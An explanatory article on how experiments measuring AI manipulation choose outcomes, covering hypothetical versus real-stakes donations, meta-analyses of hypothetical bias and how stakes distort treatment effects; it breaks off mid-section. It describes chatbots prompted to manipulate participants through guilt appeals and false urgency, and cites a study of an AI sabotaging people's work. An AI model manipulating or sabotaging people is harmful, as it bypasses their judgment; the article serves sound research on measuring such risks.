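# Hypothetical choices and small real-stakes behavior as outcomes in AI manipulation studies

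## What experiments on AI manipulation measure

Experiments on AI manipulation test whether a conversation with an AI system can change what people think or do in ways that bypass their judgment. Researchers recruit volunteers, have some of them talk to a chatbot instructed to push a particular view, and then record an outcome measure for each person, such as an opinion, a plan, a choice or a payment. Any conclusion about manipulation depends on that measure.

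According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, studies of AI manipulation generally measure how far people say they agree with a statement before and after they read AI-written text or talk to a model. Some experiments published in 2026 also measured actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a study bonus. The choice of measure matters because people can come to support a cause without acting on it, or give money to it without changing their opinion.

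### A typical experiment

Researchers recruit participants through online platforms where people complete short tasks for pay. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited British participants on one such platform, Prolific, and paid them about £12 an hour. Participants in these experiments first rate a statement or an option on a scale, such as 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to one of two or more conditions.

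In the main condition, the participant exchanges messages with a language model for a few minutes. Conversations in the petition experiments averaged about five turns and seven minutes. A system prompt, a set of instructions that the participant does not see, tells the model to argue for one side. The comparison condition differs between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues had people in this condition chat with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), they turned over information cards that leaned towards one side. Comparison with a neutral chat measures the effect of the persuasive conversation against no persuasion at all, while comparison with slanted cards measures what the conversation adds to slanted reading. The cards are a harder test for the chatbot because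 good cards leave less for it to add.

Afterwards, participants give a final rating and, in some studies, make a decision about money or a signature. In a debriefing at the end, the researchers explain what they were studying and correct any false information they gave participants. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and a written explanation, with a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood.

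### Manipulation and persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or subverts the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

Suppose a chatbot is told to raise money for a charity that provides school meals. One version explains accurately what £1 buys. Another tells participants that a child will go hungry because of their selfishness. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) uses a nearly identical case, an AI prompted to guilt-trip someone into donating, as an example of influence that bypasses rational deliberation.

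Distinguishing manipulation from other influence in general is much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophical definitions into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. All three face counterexamples. Requiring manipulation to be hidden from its target excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. If manipulation includes every influence that isn't rational, dressing up for a job interview counts. Trickery fits deception and gaslighting, but peer pressure can work on someone who believes nothing false. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation takes that form.

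Klenk's own proposal is that influence is manipulative when the influencer aims to be effective but did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. On this account, a system tuned purely to maximize donations could manipulate donors even if every sentence it produced were true.

A donation figure doesn't show whether a chatbot manipulated people under any of these definitions. If 60 out of 100 people donate after talking to an honest chatbot, and 60 out of 100 donate after talking to one that tries to make them feel guilty, the two results are identical. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy". It measures whether people changed, regardless of whether the conversations contained manipulative tactics, ordinary arguments or both.

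Researchers need other evidence to tell what means a chatbot used. They can examine transcripts, as Akbulut and colleagues did by using a second language model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. But transcripts can be ambiguous, and Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. Researchers can also compare a chatbot instructed to manipulate with one instructed to persuade honestly. A difference in outcomes then gives some evidence about the tactics. Whether participants ended up worse off is a separate question, and a donation to a good charity is a poor measure of harm.

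### Five kinds of outcome

Take the school-meals charity again, and a participant who has just finished talking to the chatbot. Here are five things the researchers could record.

| Outcome | Question for the participant | Cost the participant expects | What happens afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated attitude | How strongly do you support this charity, from 0 to 100? | None | Nothing |
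| Stated intention | Would you be willing to give to it? | None yet | Nothing, unless the participant later acts |
| Hypothetical choice | Imagine you had £1. How much of it would you give? | None | Nothing, as the participant knows |
| Ostensible donation | You have a £1 bonus. How much of it will you give? | Up to £1 | The charity gets nothing, though the participant believes it will |
| Real donation | You have a £1 bonus. How much of it will you give? | Up to £1 | The charity gets the money |

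An attitude rating is easy to collect and detects small shifts, such as from 55 to 63, but it covers only the participant's view of the charity. A stated intention to donate concerns the participant's own behavior but leaves the amount and date open, so someone can sincerely answer yes and never give.

The imagined division of £1 adds a budget, so every penny for the charity comes out of what the participant would keep. But a generous answer still costs the participant nothing, because the money is imaginary. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online experiment with 1,195 people on a similar task, the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum with another. Answers clustered around the even split when the £1 was imaginary and were more spread out when the money was real.

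In an ostensible donation, participants expect to lose money and believe that it will do some good, but the researchers know that the donation isn't real. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, invited people to donate part of a bonus to civic non-profits invented for the study.

An ostensible donation and a real one look the same to the participant and differ only in what the researchers do with the money. If the deception works perfectly, people should behave the same way in both cases, but if they suspect a trick, the ostensible donation becomes more like an imagined choice. Gneezy points out in *Experimental methods* that someone playing the dictator game who doubts that the other player exists has no reason to act on real considerations of fairness or kindness.

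The two disciplines behind this work differ on whether researchers may deceive participants. Experimental economists have a strong norm against it, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider papers that do it. The ethical guidelines of psychological societies allow it within limits. Research on AI persuasion contains examples of both practices. Hackenburg and colleagues let people give real money from their bonuses, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a contest between AI and a professional canvassing firm over real charitable gifts.

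An action can also have consequences without costing money. Signing a real petition, for example, gives a campaign the signer's name and email address. The table runs from low stakes to high, but higher-stakes answers don't necessarily reveal more about the conversation. A person's decision about a £1 bonus depends partly on what they think of the charity and partly on how much they want the pound.

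### Two senses of "hypothetical"

The word "hypothetical" is confusing here because it can describe either a scenario or a choice. A scenario is hypothetical when the researchers made it up, such as one about a charity, investment fund or food supplement that doesn't exist, and a choice is hypothetical when nobody will carry it out. Economists who write about hypothetical stakes are referring to the choice. In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, Fitzgerald (2026) defines a real-stakes condition as one in which choices lead to real payoffs or consequences, and a hypothetical-stakes condition as one in which they don't.

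Whether a choice has real consequences is independent of whether the organization or product involved is real. If a study asks how someone would divide an imaginary £1 with Save the Children, the organization is real but no money changes hands. A researcher can also invent a token with no use, sell it to participants for their own bonus money, and promise to buy each one back for £2. The token exists only inside the experiment, but anyone who pays £2.50 for it loses 50p.

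The investment task in the Google DeepMind experiments combined a hypothetical choice with a small real-stakes one within a few minutes. Participants first split an imaginary £1,000 between two invented funds. They then learned of a £1 bonus, which they could keep or invest in the strategy they had just chosen. The funds were fictional throughout, but participants believed that investing the bonus put real money at stake.

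People have no experience with an invented product, so they may change their views on a made-up supplement more readily than on a medicine they have taken for years. Paying participants real money does not remove this problem, because it comes from the subject matter.

### Reading the numbers

A treatment effect is the difference in the average outcome between people randomly assigned to the AI conversation and people randomly assigned to the comparison condition. Suppose 500 people are assigned to a persuasive AI chat and 500 to a neutral chat. If 300 people (60%) donate after the persuasive chat and 200 (40%) donate after the neutral chat, the treatment effect is 20 percentage points.

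Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversation, which justifies attributing that difference to the conversation. Because the difference is an average, it can't show which donors gave because of the chatbot. A gain of 20 percentage points could mean that, out of every hundred people, the chatbot persuaded 25 to give and discouraged 5 who would otherwise have given.

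A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If the share of people who donate goes from 40% to 60%, it rises by 20 percentage points, and the number of donors increases by 50%. Researchers use the same unit for movements on a rating scale, which can lead to misleading comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a table of typical experiments, lists a 12-point effect on agreement about policy issues, in a study of 76,977 people, and a 40-point rise in the error rate of people whom an AI was sabotaging, in a study of 108. These figures measure different things, so their sizes can't be directly compared. Average agreement can rise 12 points because nearly everyone agrees slightly more, without anyone acting differently, whereas a 12-point rise in the share of donors means that 12 more people in every hundred gave money.

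Some studies report odds ratios instead. The odds of donating are the number of people who donate divided by the number who don't. In the example, the odds are 300/200, or 1.5, after the persuasive chat and 200/300, or about 0.67, after the neutral one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1.0 means no effect, and anything below 1.0 means donating was less likely after the persuasive chat.

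The odds ratio of 2.25 here means 1.5 times as many donors, though it is easy to misread as 2.25 times as many. The same odds ratio can also describe very different changes. If only 2% of the comparison group donated, an odds ratio of 2.25 would mean about 4.4% of the other group did, a gain of 2.4 percentage points rather than 20. Akbulut and colleagues give their main results as odds ratios and Hackenburg and colleagues mostly use percentage points, so readers need the underlying rates to compare the two projects' headline figures.

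A measure is incentive-compatible if participants do best by choosing what they actually prefer. A standard example is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which measures willingness to pay, the most someone would pay for something. The participant states a maximum price for a mug, and a computer draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated maximum, the participant buys the mug at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. Suppose the mug is worth £4 to her. If she says £6 and the computer draws £5, she pays £1 more than the mug is worth to her. If she says £2 and the computer draws £3, she misses the chance to buy it for £1 less than it is worth to her. She avoids both losses by saying £4.

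Splitting a real £1 with a charity is also incentive-compatible, but more simply, because a person who would rather keep 70p does best by keeping 70p. Splitting an imaginary £1 is not incentive-compatible, since participants have no financial reason to lie about what they would do or to think hard about it. Akbulut and colleagues describe their experiment as incentive-compatible even though its payments were ostensible. That description holds only if participants believed what they read.

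### Why the stakes stay small

The experiments, like these examples, involve tiny sums. Bonuses in the petition study ran from 50p to £4, and the British participants in the Google DeepMind policy task had £3 to give away. The most direct test of whether a chatbot could talk people out of their savings would put those savings at risk, and no ethics board should approve that. Akbulut and colleagues call inducing real harm in experiments on people indefensible, citing the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of principles for research on human subjects. They instead used low-level, ostensible harm as an indicator of larger risks.

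Other studies also limit the content of the conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people that measured only beliefs, left out extreme cases such as encouragement of self-harm and severe coercion. The paper acknowledges that its data may therefore underestimate manipulation where more is at stake.

Cost is another reason to keep the stakes small. A £3 bonus for each of 10,000 people costs £30,000. A £300 bonus, which many participants would think about much harder, would cost £3 million.

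## Hypothetical bias: how unpaid answers differ from paid choices

People tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. The simplest version, hypothetical bias in levels, is the average difference between answers under hypothetical and real stakes.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys about things that aren't sold in shops, such as a protected forest or a cleaner river. Governments want to compare the value of these things with their cost, so economists ask people how much they would pay for them. To check how far to trust the answers, researchers run a second version in which people pay real money.

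In *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019) reviewed 50 papers that compared hypothetical payments with real ones. In one experiment, on protecting rainforest land, women offered an average of $27.97 when the question was hypothetical and paid an average of $3.23 when it was real. Men offered $72.22 and paid $6.14. The hypothetical average was 8.7 times the real one for women and 11.8 times for men, the highest ratio that Kanya and colleagues found in any comparison of averages.

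In the same results, the gap between men and women looks larger in dollars than as a ratio. Men overstated by about $66 and women by about $25, and *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes the men's bias as three times the women's. Measured as a ratio, the men's bias is only about a third larger. Meta-analyses mostly use ratios, which allow comparisons between goods as different as a chocolate bar and a forest.

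### How large is the bias?

In a 2001 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 29 studies, the economists John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three. In 2005, Murphy, Allen and colleagues published *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, which included only studies that used the same method to ask the hypothetical question and the real one. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, which sounds far smaller than the 2001 figure.

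But the mean ratio in those 83 comparisons was 2.60, which isn't far from three. The median was 1.35, so in half of the comparisons people overstated by 35% or less. The mean is nearly twice as high because of a few very large ratios. The ten largest average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54. The same data can therefore be described as showing that people overstate by a third or by a factor of two and a half, depending on whether the median or the mean is used.

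Fitzgerald gives the range of meta-analytic estimates of hypothetical bias as 35% to 200%, but the 35% is Murphy's median and the 200% is List and Gallet's mean. Much of that range comes from comparing two different kinds of average.

The median is a better guide to a typical study, but it is less reassuring for someone planning a new one, who can't know in advance whether it will be among the ten extreme cases. Murphy and colleagues looked for a pattern in those cases, found none, and warned against dismissing them as outliers.

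List and Gallet also found greater bias in willingness to accept, the least that someone would take to give a thing up. Murphy and colleagues showed that this finding depended on two of only eight observations. Both came from a single study, which used an auction for the real values and an open question for the hypothetical ones, and their ratios of hypothetical to real value were at least 17 times the mean of the other six.

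The estimated bias also depends on how comparisons are weighted. Kanya and colleagues found an unweighted mean ratio of 3.2 across the 84 comparisons in their review that reported averages for both hypothetical and real payments. Only 54 of these included enough information to judge their precision, and pooling those 54 with more weight on the more precise ones gave a ratio of 1.79. For other studies, which recorded only the share of people who said yes at a given price, the pooled odds ratio was 2.37. At that odds ratio, if 40% of people really pay, about 61% say they would.

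Kanya and colleagues doubt that the whole gap between unpaid answers and paid choices is hypothetical bias. In about a quarter of their comparisons, the hypothetical and real questions used different formats, which could itself produce a gap. For example, researchers might haggle upwards in the survey and then offer a single take-it-or-leave-it price when the payment was real.

The lowest estimate is for ordinary consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that hypothetical answers overstated willingness to pay by 21% on average. They left out public goods, where most of the very large ratios in Kanya's review occur. They also dropped two extreme ratios, of about eight and nine, and averaged the logarithms of the rest, which reduces the influence of very large ratios compared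 with an ordinary mean.

Schmidt and Bijmolt say they used natural logarithms, which would convert their average of 0.189 to a ratio of 1.21. But the logarithms they print for the two discarded ratios, 0.91 and 0.96, are in base 10 (the natural logarithms would be about 2.1 and 2.2). If the other 115 are in base 10 too, the average overstatement would be about 54% rather than 21%.

*Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covered 462 observations from 87 studies, including public and private goods. The mean hypothetical bias was 2.11 and the median was 1.41.

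| Meta-analysis | Sample | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List and Gallet | 29 studies, public and private goods | About 3 | Not given |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 84 comparisons of averages | 3.2 (1.79 for the 54 pooled by precision) | Not given |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, consumer goods only | 1.21 (from logarithms) | Not given |
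| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 observations | 2.11 | 1.41 |

So in a typical study people overstate by something like 35% to 40%, and in a minority of studies they overstate several times over.

Evidence is mixed on whether hypothetical bias is larger for public goods, the category that includes most good causes. Kanya and colleagues report a raw average ratio of 4.92 for purely public goods and 2.49 for purely private ones. Their average is also higher for comparisons in which people paid by donation (4.53) than for those with an ordinary cash fee (2.83). But Atozou and colleagues found almost identical medians, 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones, and no significant difference after adjusting for how each study was run. Earlier meta-analyses disagree about which type of good shows the larger bias. A few very large ratios for public goods could explain why the means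 differ while the medians are similar, but these summary figures alone can't confirm that.

### Why people overstate

Murphy and colleagues noted that no comprehensive theory of hypothetical bias existed, and Kanya and colleagues still had none 14 years later. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together.

One explanation for hypothetical bias is that imaginary spending has no budget. People can promise $200 for a forest without considering what else they need the money for. If this is right, the bias should grow with the sums involved, and in Murphy and colleagues' model it does. The model predicts essentially no bias for a hypothetical value of $10, a ratio of hypothetical to real value of 1.5 at $21.50, and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Part of this pattern is automatic, because overstatement itself raises the hypothetical value. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a much weaker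 relationship for consumer goods, with each extra dollar of product value adding about 0.02% to the ratio. The budget explanation is also weak when the experimenter supplies the money, because an imaginary £1 bonus is as limited as a real one.

Another possible cause is the wish to look generous, including to oneself. Haghani and colleagues describe two experiments by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter that tested this. Hypothetical choices about contributing to a wildlife campaign gave significantly higher values than real ones, but there was no significant bias when people made choices about a voucher for their own use. A separate team found the same contrast between planting trees in public spaces and a private good.

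Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter also concluded that real donations in an experiment may be an inaccurate benchmark. People enjoy feeling generous when the money is real too, so an experiment that invites them to support a good cause may lead them to give more than they would elsewhere. Receiving the money as a windfall may also raise giving. If so, hypothetical answers overstate what people would give elsewhere by even more than they overstate real donations in the experiment.

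People may also think less carefully about a choice when nothing is at stake. Fitzgerald cites a survey of 31 studies. In almost all of them, real stakes brought choices closer to the values theory predicted. Carelessness alone would scatter answers in both directions, which need not change the average. But if most people would really give close to nothing, careless answers can only be too high, which raises the average.

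Hypothetical answers aren't always more scattered than paid ones, however. In dictator games, hypothetical divisions cluster around the even split, which looks more like people giving the respectable answer than people failing to concentrate.

### Strategic answers and consequentiality

The remaining explanation is that people answer strategically. Suppose a survey asks whether you would donate £20 towards a new park. If you like the idea, you do best by saying yes even if you would never give £20, because a yes makes it more likely that someone will start raising money, and you can still refuse to donate later. People may also answer strategically about private goods. They may exaggerate their interest in a new product so that the company launches it or, as Schmidt and Bijmolt point out, adjust their answer in the hope of influencing its price.

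*Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, by Little, Broadbent and Berrens, describes a theory of this problem by the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves. Carson and Groves argue that calling every unpaid survey "hypothetical" hides an important distinction. A survey is consequential if respondents think their answers might influence a real decision, and inconsequential if they don't. People have no reason to take an inconsequential survey seriously, so economic theory makes no prediction about their answers. In a consequential survey, they have reasons to answer in particular ways, which theorists can work out.

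People don't always answer consequential surveys honestly, as the park donation shows. A binding referendum gives them more reason to. Suppose everyone will pay £20 in tax if most people vote for the park, and nobody will pay otherwise. A yes vote makes both the park and the tax more likely, so it's in your interest to vote yes only if the park is worth at least £20 to you.

Little and colleagues checked this against 220 comparisons from 96 studies. About 60% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant gap between hypothetical and real answers. For referendums on public goods, the chance of a gap was 31 percentage points lower than for yes-or-no questions about buying private goods. Yes-or-no questions about donating to public goods were no less likely to show a gap than the questions about private goods. Both results fit the theory. A third result fits less well. Asking people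 to name an amount for a public good reduced the chance of a gap by about as much as a referendum did, although an open question gives them no comparable reason to be honest.

### Remedies

A cheap-talk script is a short passage that respondents read before the valuation question. In it, researchers might explain that people in surveys often promise more than they pay, and ask respondents to answer as if they were about to pay. Certainty questions come after the valuation question. Researchers ask everyone who said yes how sure they are, and count the unsure ones as no. In a consequentiality statement, researchers tell respondents that officials or managers will use the results, so that they have a reason to take the question seriously.

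These remedies reduce the bias. Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that had measured it both with and without some correction, and the average ratio fell in every one. The median across the nine fell from 2.66 to 1.18, and the mean from 5.42 to 1.59. This is better evidence than a comparison between corrected and uncorrected studies, which may differ in other ways. However, the nine studies started with an unusually large bias, so there was more to remove. Using 131 studies, Penn and Hu (2018) also found in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* that all of these techniques help.

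Certainty questions reduce hypothetical bias the most. In the model of Atozou and colleagues, certainty questions cut the ratio of hypothetical to real payment by nearly half, while cheap talk cuts it by about a quarter. A ratio of 2 would become roughly 1.05 with certainty questions and 1.5 with cheap talk. Little and colleagues also found a larger effect for certainty questions, which lowered the chance of a significant gap by 68 percentage points, compared with 44 for cheap talk.

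That doesn't make certainty questions the more accurate method. They can only turn a yes into a no, so a strict enough cutoff will remove any overstatement and then produce an understatement. In the uncorrected observations of Atozou and colleagues, the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.58. Cutting it by nearly half gives about 0.83, which would understate what people really pay. Researchers need data on real payments to know where to set the cutoff.

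There is much less evidence on consequentiality statements. Only 17 of the observations in Atozou and colleagues' data involved an explicit question about consequences. Such statements also work only when the researcher can make them truthfully. A researcher can tell people that a city council will read their answers about a park, but not that anyone will act on their answers about an invented charity.

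### Choices that barely change

Willingness to pay is not the only thing that economists measure, and some other choices come out much the same with or without money.

The best example is a study of patience, *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2020), in which researchers gave people 20 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, such as €10 today or €12 in a month. Half of the choices were between money today and money in one month, and half were between money in one month and money in seven. The researchers randomly assigned participants to real payment, no payment, or a one-in-ten chance of payment.

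Among 120 students in Seville, those with real payment and those with none both chose to wait in an average of 5.6 of the ten short-delay decisions. For the long delay, the averages were 2.7 with payment and 2.8 without. In a repeat of the experiment with 721 households in northern Nigeria, people were less patient, but again the paid and unpaid groups did not differ significantly.

Failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that there isn't one, especially with about 40 students per group. Brañas-Garza and colleagues therefore also tested whether any difference was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, which they treated as small enough to ignore. The difference was that small on all four of their measures of patience in Nigeria but on only one in Seville, where the other three estimates were too imprecise to tell. In Nigeria, though, about 65% of participants took the earlier money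 in every short-delay decision, and 80% did so in every long-delay one. This left little room for hypothetical payment to make participants look less patient.

In Nigeria, hypothetical choices about the long delay varied about 21% more than paid ones, so a researcher would need a sample almost 50% larger to get equally precise results. Paying one person in ten, a popular way to save money, made the long-delay choices even more variable than paying nobody did, and it also shifted the average towards patience.

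The evidence on risk is more mixed. Fitzgerald describes two recent experiments on choices between safer and riskier gambles, in which the average number of safe or risky choices did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical stakes. Older experiments with similar lists of choices found a difference. Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn against extending their result on patience to risk, or to choices that affect other people. They consider the evidence that real money matters clearest for choices that affect others, such as dividing money with a stranger. Fitzgerald also counts 26 out of 36 studies in an older review in which hypothetical stakes shifted the average or typical value of at least one outcome.

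The self-image explanation would account for some of this. Taking €10 today instead of €12 next month doesn't make anyone look selfish, and people gain nothing by claiming to be patient. Keeping the whole pound while a stranger gets nothing is embarrassing, and when the pound is imaginary, people can avoid the embarrassment by saying they would share it, without giving up any money.

### Which AI outcomes are most at risk?

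None of these meta-analyses covers conversations with AI, so we can only infer that they apply to AI experiments from how similar the choices are. That inference is only about the level of the answers, because an equal overstatement in the AI and comparison groups cancels out of the treatment effect.

Imagined donations seem most prone to hypothetical bias. They let people seem generous to a good cause without spending anything, and donations have some of the highest ratios of hypothetical to real amounts in the literature. If people say after a chatbot conversation that they would give 60p of an imaginary £1, they would probably give less of a real one. It is hard to say how much less, because the sums in AI experiments are tiny and Murphy and colleagues' model predicts little bias for small amounts.

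Saying one would sign a petition for a public cause has the same appeal as saying one would donate to it. If the campaign is real, supporters also have a strategic reason to say yes. But signing usually costs no money, so the willingness-to-pay ratios can't be used to estimate the gap between saying one would sign and actually signing.

Choices about invented products, such as a food supplement, are closer to those in the consumer-goods studies. An overstatement of a fifth to a half would therefore be unsurprising, but there is little reason to expect the tenfold gaps sometimes found for public goods.

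Investment choices resemble those in the experiments on patience and risk. Participants in the Google DeepMind study split an imaginary £1,000 between two funds. Neither fund was the generous choice and the total was fixed, so there is no obvious reason why using imaginary money would shift the average split in one direction. Individual answers may still be careless, and a person who would gamble with an imaginary £1,000 might be far more cautious with real money.

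## Whether hypothetical stakes distort the measured effect of an AI

People promise more than they give when the money is imaginary, but this does not necessarily make experiments with imaginary donations overstate an AI's influence. Researchers measure that influence by subtracting the comparison group's average donation from the AI group's. If everyone promises 30p more than they would really give, both averages rise by 30p and the difference stays the same.

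The conclusion also requires that people who have talked to the AI overstate by more than people who haven't. The studies of willingness to pay don't show this, because they compare hypothetical and real payments without trying to persuade anyone.

Hypothetical stakes might still exaggerate an AI's effect. After several minutes with a chatbot that asks for a donation, people might agree to an imaginary gift out of politeness, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find, but keep the money if it were real. A hypothetical experiment could also understate the chatbot's influence. Fitzgerald suggests that inattentive people in a hypothetical dictator game may split the money evenly, whichever version of the game they are playing. A chatbot would barely change what these people give.

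### Levels and effects

Fitzgerald distinguishes two kinds of experiment. An elicitation experiment measures a level, such as the average price people would pay for a yogurt. An intervention experiment measures how much something, such as a sustainability label on the pot, changes that level. Most research on hypothetical bias is about levels, but experiments on AI influence are intervention experiments.

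Applied to a chatbot that asks for donations, and leaving out random differences between people, Fitzgerald's model is:

Y = α + δS + βD + γ(S × D)

Y is the amount donated. S is 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real. D is 1 for people who talk to the AI and 0 for the comparison group. This gives four averages:

| Stakes | Comparison group | AI group | Effect of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
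| Real | α | α + β | β |
| Hypothetical | α + δ | α + δ + β + γ | β + γ |

The comparison group overstates by δ and the AI group by δ + γ. When researchers subtract the comparison group's result from the AI group's, δ cancels and γ remains, so γ is the hypothetical bias in the treatment effect. A hypothetical experiment measures the effect correctly only if γ is zero, whatever the size of δ.

Here are four invented experiments in which people can give away a £1 bonus. In the first three they can give some or all of it. In the last they must give all or none, so an average of 40p means that 40% of people chose to give.

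| Invented case | Real stakes: comparison, AI | Hypothetical stakes: comparison, AI | Real effect | Hypothetical effect | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone adds 30p | 20p, 30p | 50p, 60p | 10p | 10p | 0 |
| Equal averages | 30p, 40p | 25p, 45p | 10p | 20p | +10p |
| Everyone doubles | 20p, 30p | 40p, 60p | 10p | 20p | +10p |
| Nearly everyone says yes | 40p, 60p | 95p, 98p | 20p | 3p | −17p |

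If everyone gives 30p more when donations are hypothetical, hypothetical donations are more than twice the real ones, but the measured effect of the AI is the same. In the case with equal averages, people give 35p on average under both kinds of stakes, but the measured effect is twice as large when the stakes are hypothetical. A researcher who compared only the overall averages in that second case would wrongly conclude that stakes don't matter.

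The doubling case is the most favorable to the original argument. If people overstate in proportion to what they would really give, a chatbot that raises real giving also raises the amount of overstatement. The meta-analyses of willingness to pay report overstatement as a ratio, but a ratio averaged across many studies doesn't show that the same ratio would hold in an AI group and a comparison group. Proportional overstatement also leaves the percentage effect unchanged, so in this example the AI raises donations by 50% whether the money is real or not.

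In the last case, almost everyone in the hypothetical experiment's comparison group promises the money, so the chatbot can add very little. This ceiling effect arises because people severely overstate their generosity, and it makes the AI look much less influential than it is.

An ordinary study of hypothetical bias can't distinguish these cases. If it has no AI group, it estimates only δ. If it has one but reports only the average difference between hypothetical and real stakes, it estimates δ plus γ times the share of people in the AI group. When half the people are in the AI group, this equals δ + γ/2, which is zero in the equal-averages case, where δ is −5p and γ is +10p.

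Some researchers nevertheless cite studies of levels to justify leaving out real payments. Fitzgerald looked at 46 articles that cited either the study of patience in Spain and Nigeria or a companion study on risk, both of which found little difference in levels. Fifteen of the articles used the citation to justify relying on data from purely hypothetical experiments.

### Three re-analyses

Fitzgerald re-analyzed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and another factor, to see how much the two biases differ in practice. The three aren't a representative sample, because few experiments had suitable public data and Fitzgerald found one of them because a former instructor had co-written it.

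These estimates are from Fitzgerald's 2024 working paper, with standard errors in brackets. Each true value probably lies within about two standard errors of its estimate.

| Experiment | Treatment | Average change under hypothetical stakes | Change in the treatment effect (γ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator game | "Give" instead of "take" wording | +9.3 points in the percentage transferred (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
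| Buying yogurt | Virtual-reality shop | +18.2 points in the percentage of decisions to buy (4) | +4.9 points (8) |
| Estimating numbers | An arbitrary number seen first | +6.0 on a 0–100 scale (2.3) | +0.02 for each point of the arbitrary number (0.07) |

Ceccato and colleagues ran a dictator game in which people divided €5 between an envelope for themselves and one for someone else. The money started in their own envelope with "give" wording and in the other person's with "take" wording. Hypothetical stakes raised the average transfer, but the estimate of γ is negative. If half the participants saw each wording, the estimates imply that people overstated their transfers by about 14 points with "take" wording and 4.5 points with "give" wording. A difference like this would distort a treatment effect, but the estimate of γ is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to just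 above zero.

The yogurt experiment, by Fang and colleagues, is harder to interpret. Participants chose between two yogurts and buying nothing, either in a virtual-reality supermarket or from ordinary product information. The estimate of γ is less than a third of the bias in levels, but its standard error is so large that Fitzgerald couldn't distinguish the two statistically. Also, outside virtual reality, everyone with real stakes saw nutritional labels, while some of those with hypothetical stakes saw only photographs. Part of γ could therefore come from this difference in product information rather than from the stakes.

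The purchase rate under hypothetical stakes also seems to have been close to its maximum in this experiment, so virtual reality had little room to increase it. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, can't exceed about 0.5 for a yes-or-no decision. Hypothetical stakes reduced it by 0.16 and raised purchases by 18 percentage points, which is only possible if people chose to buy in at least about 87% of the hypothetical decisions.

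In the third experiment, by Enke and colleagues, people saw an arbitrary number and then estimated a quantity, such as the population of Uzbekistan in millions. Estimates tend to move towards the arbitrary number, which is called anchoring. Fitzgerald reports that γ is 99.7% smaller than the bias in levels, but most of that contrast comes from the units, as Fitzgerald partly acknowledges. The bias in levels is how much estimates change when stakes switch from real to hypothetical, while γ is how much that switch changes the effect of a single point of the arbitrary number. For a 50-point rise in that number, γ would amount to about one point, with a confidence interval from roughly −6 to +8. Everyone also answered the unpaid question first, so the effect of stakes is mixed up with the effect of order.

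None of the three estimates of γ differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The estimates show that the bias in levels predicts γ poorly, but they don't establish that hypothetical stakes usually distort treatment effects.

Fitzgerald also cites a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024) that found a much clearer reversal. Donation-based incentives significantly reduced people's stated preference for vaccination but significantly increased actual vaccination, even though stated and actual choices were strongly correlated. Stated choices can therefore predict well who will act and still indicate the wrong direction for a treatment effect.

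### When the treatment is money

Two other experiments tested how people respond to real and hypothetical sums of money, and they point in opposite directions.

In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), Berke, Mahari and colleagues had 6,325 people download their Amazon purchase histories and then asked them to share the data. The researchers randomly offered some of them a bonus of 5, 20 or 50 cents. People who refused then answered hypothetical questions about whether they would have shared for a larger bonus, up to $1.

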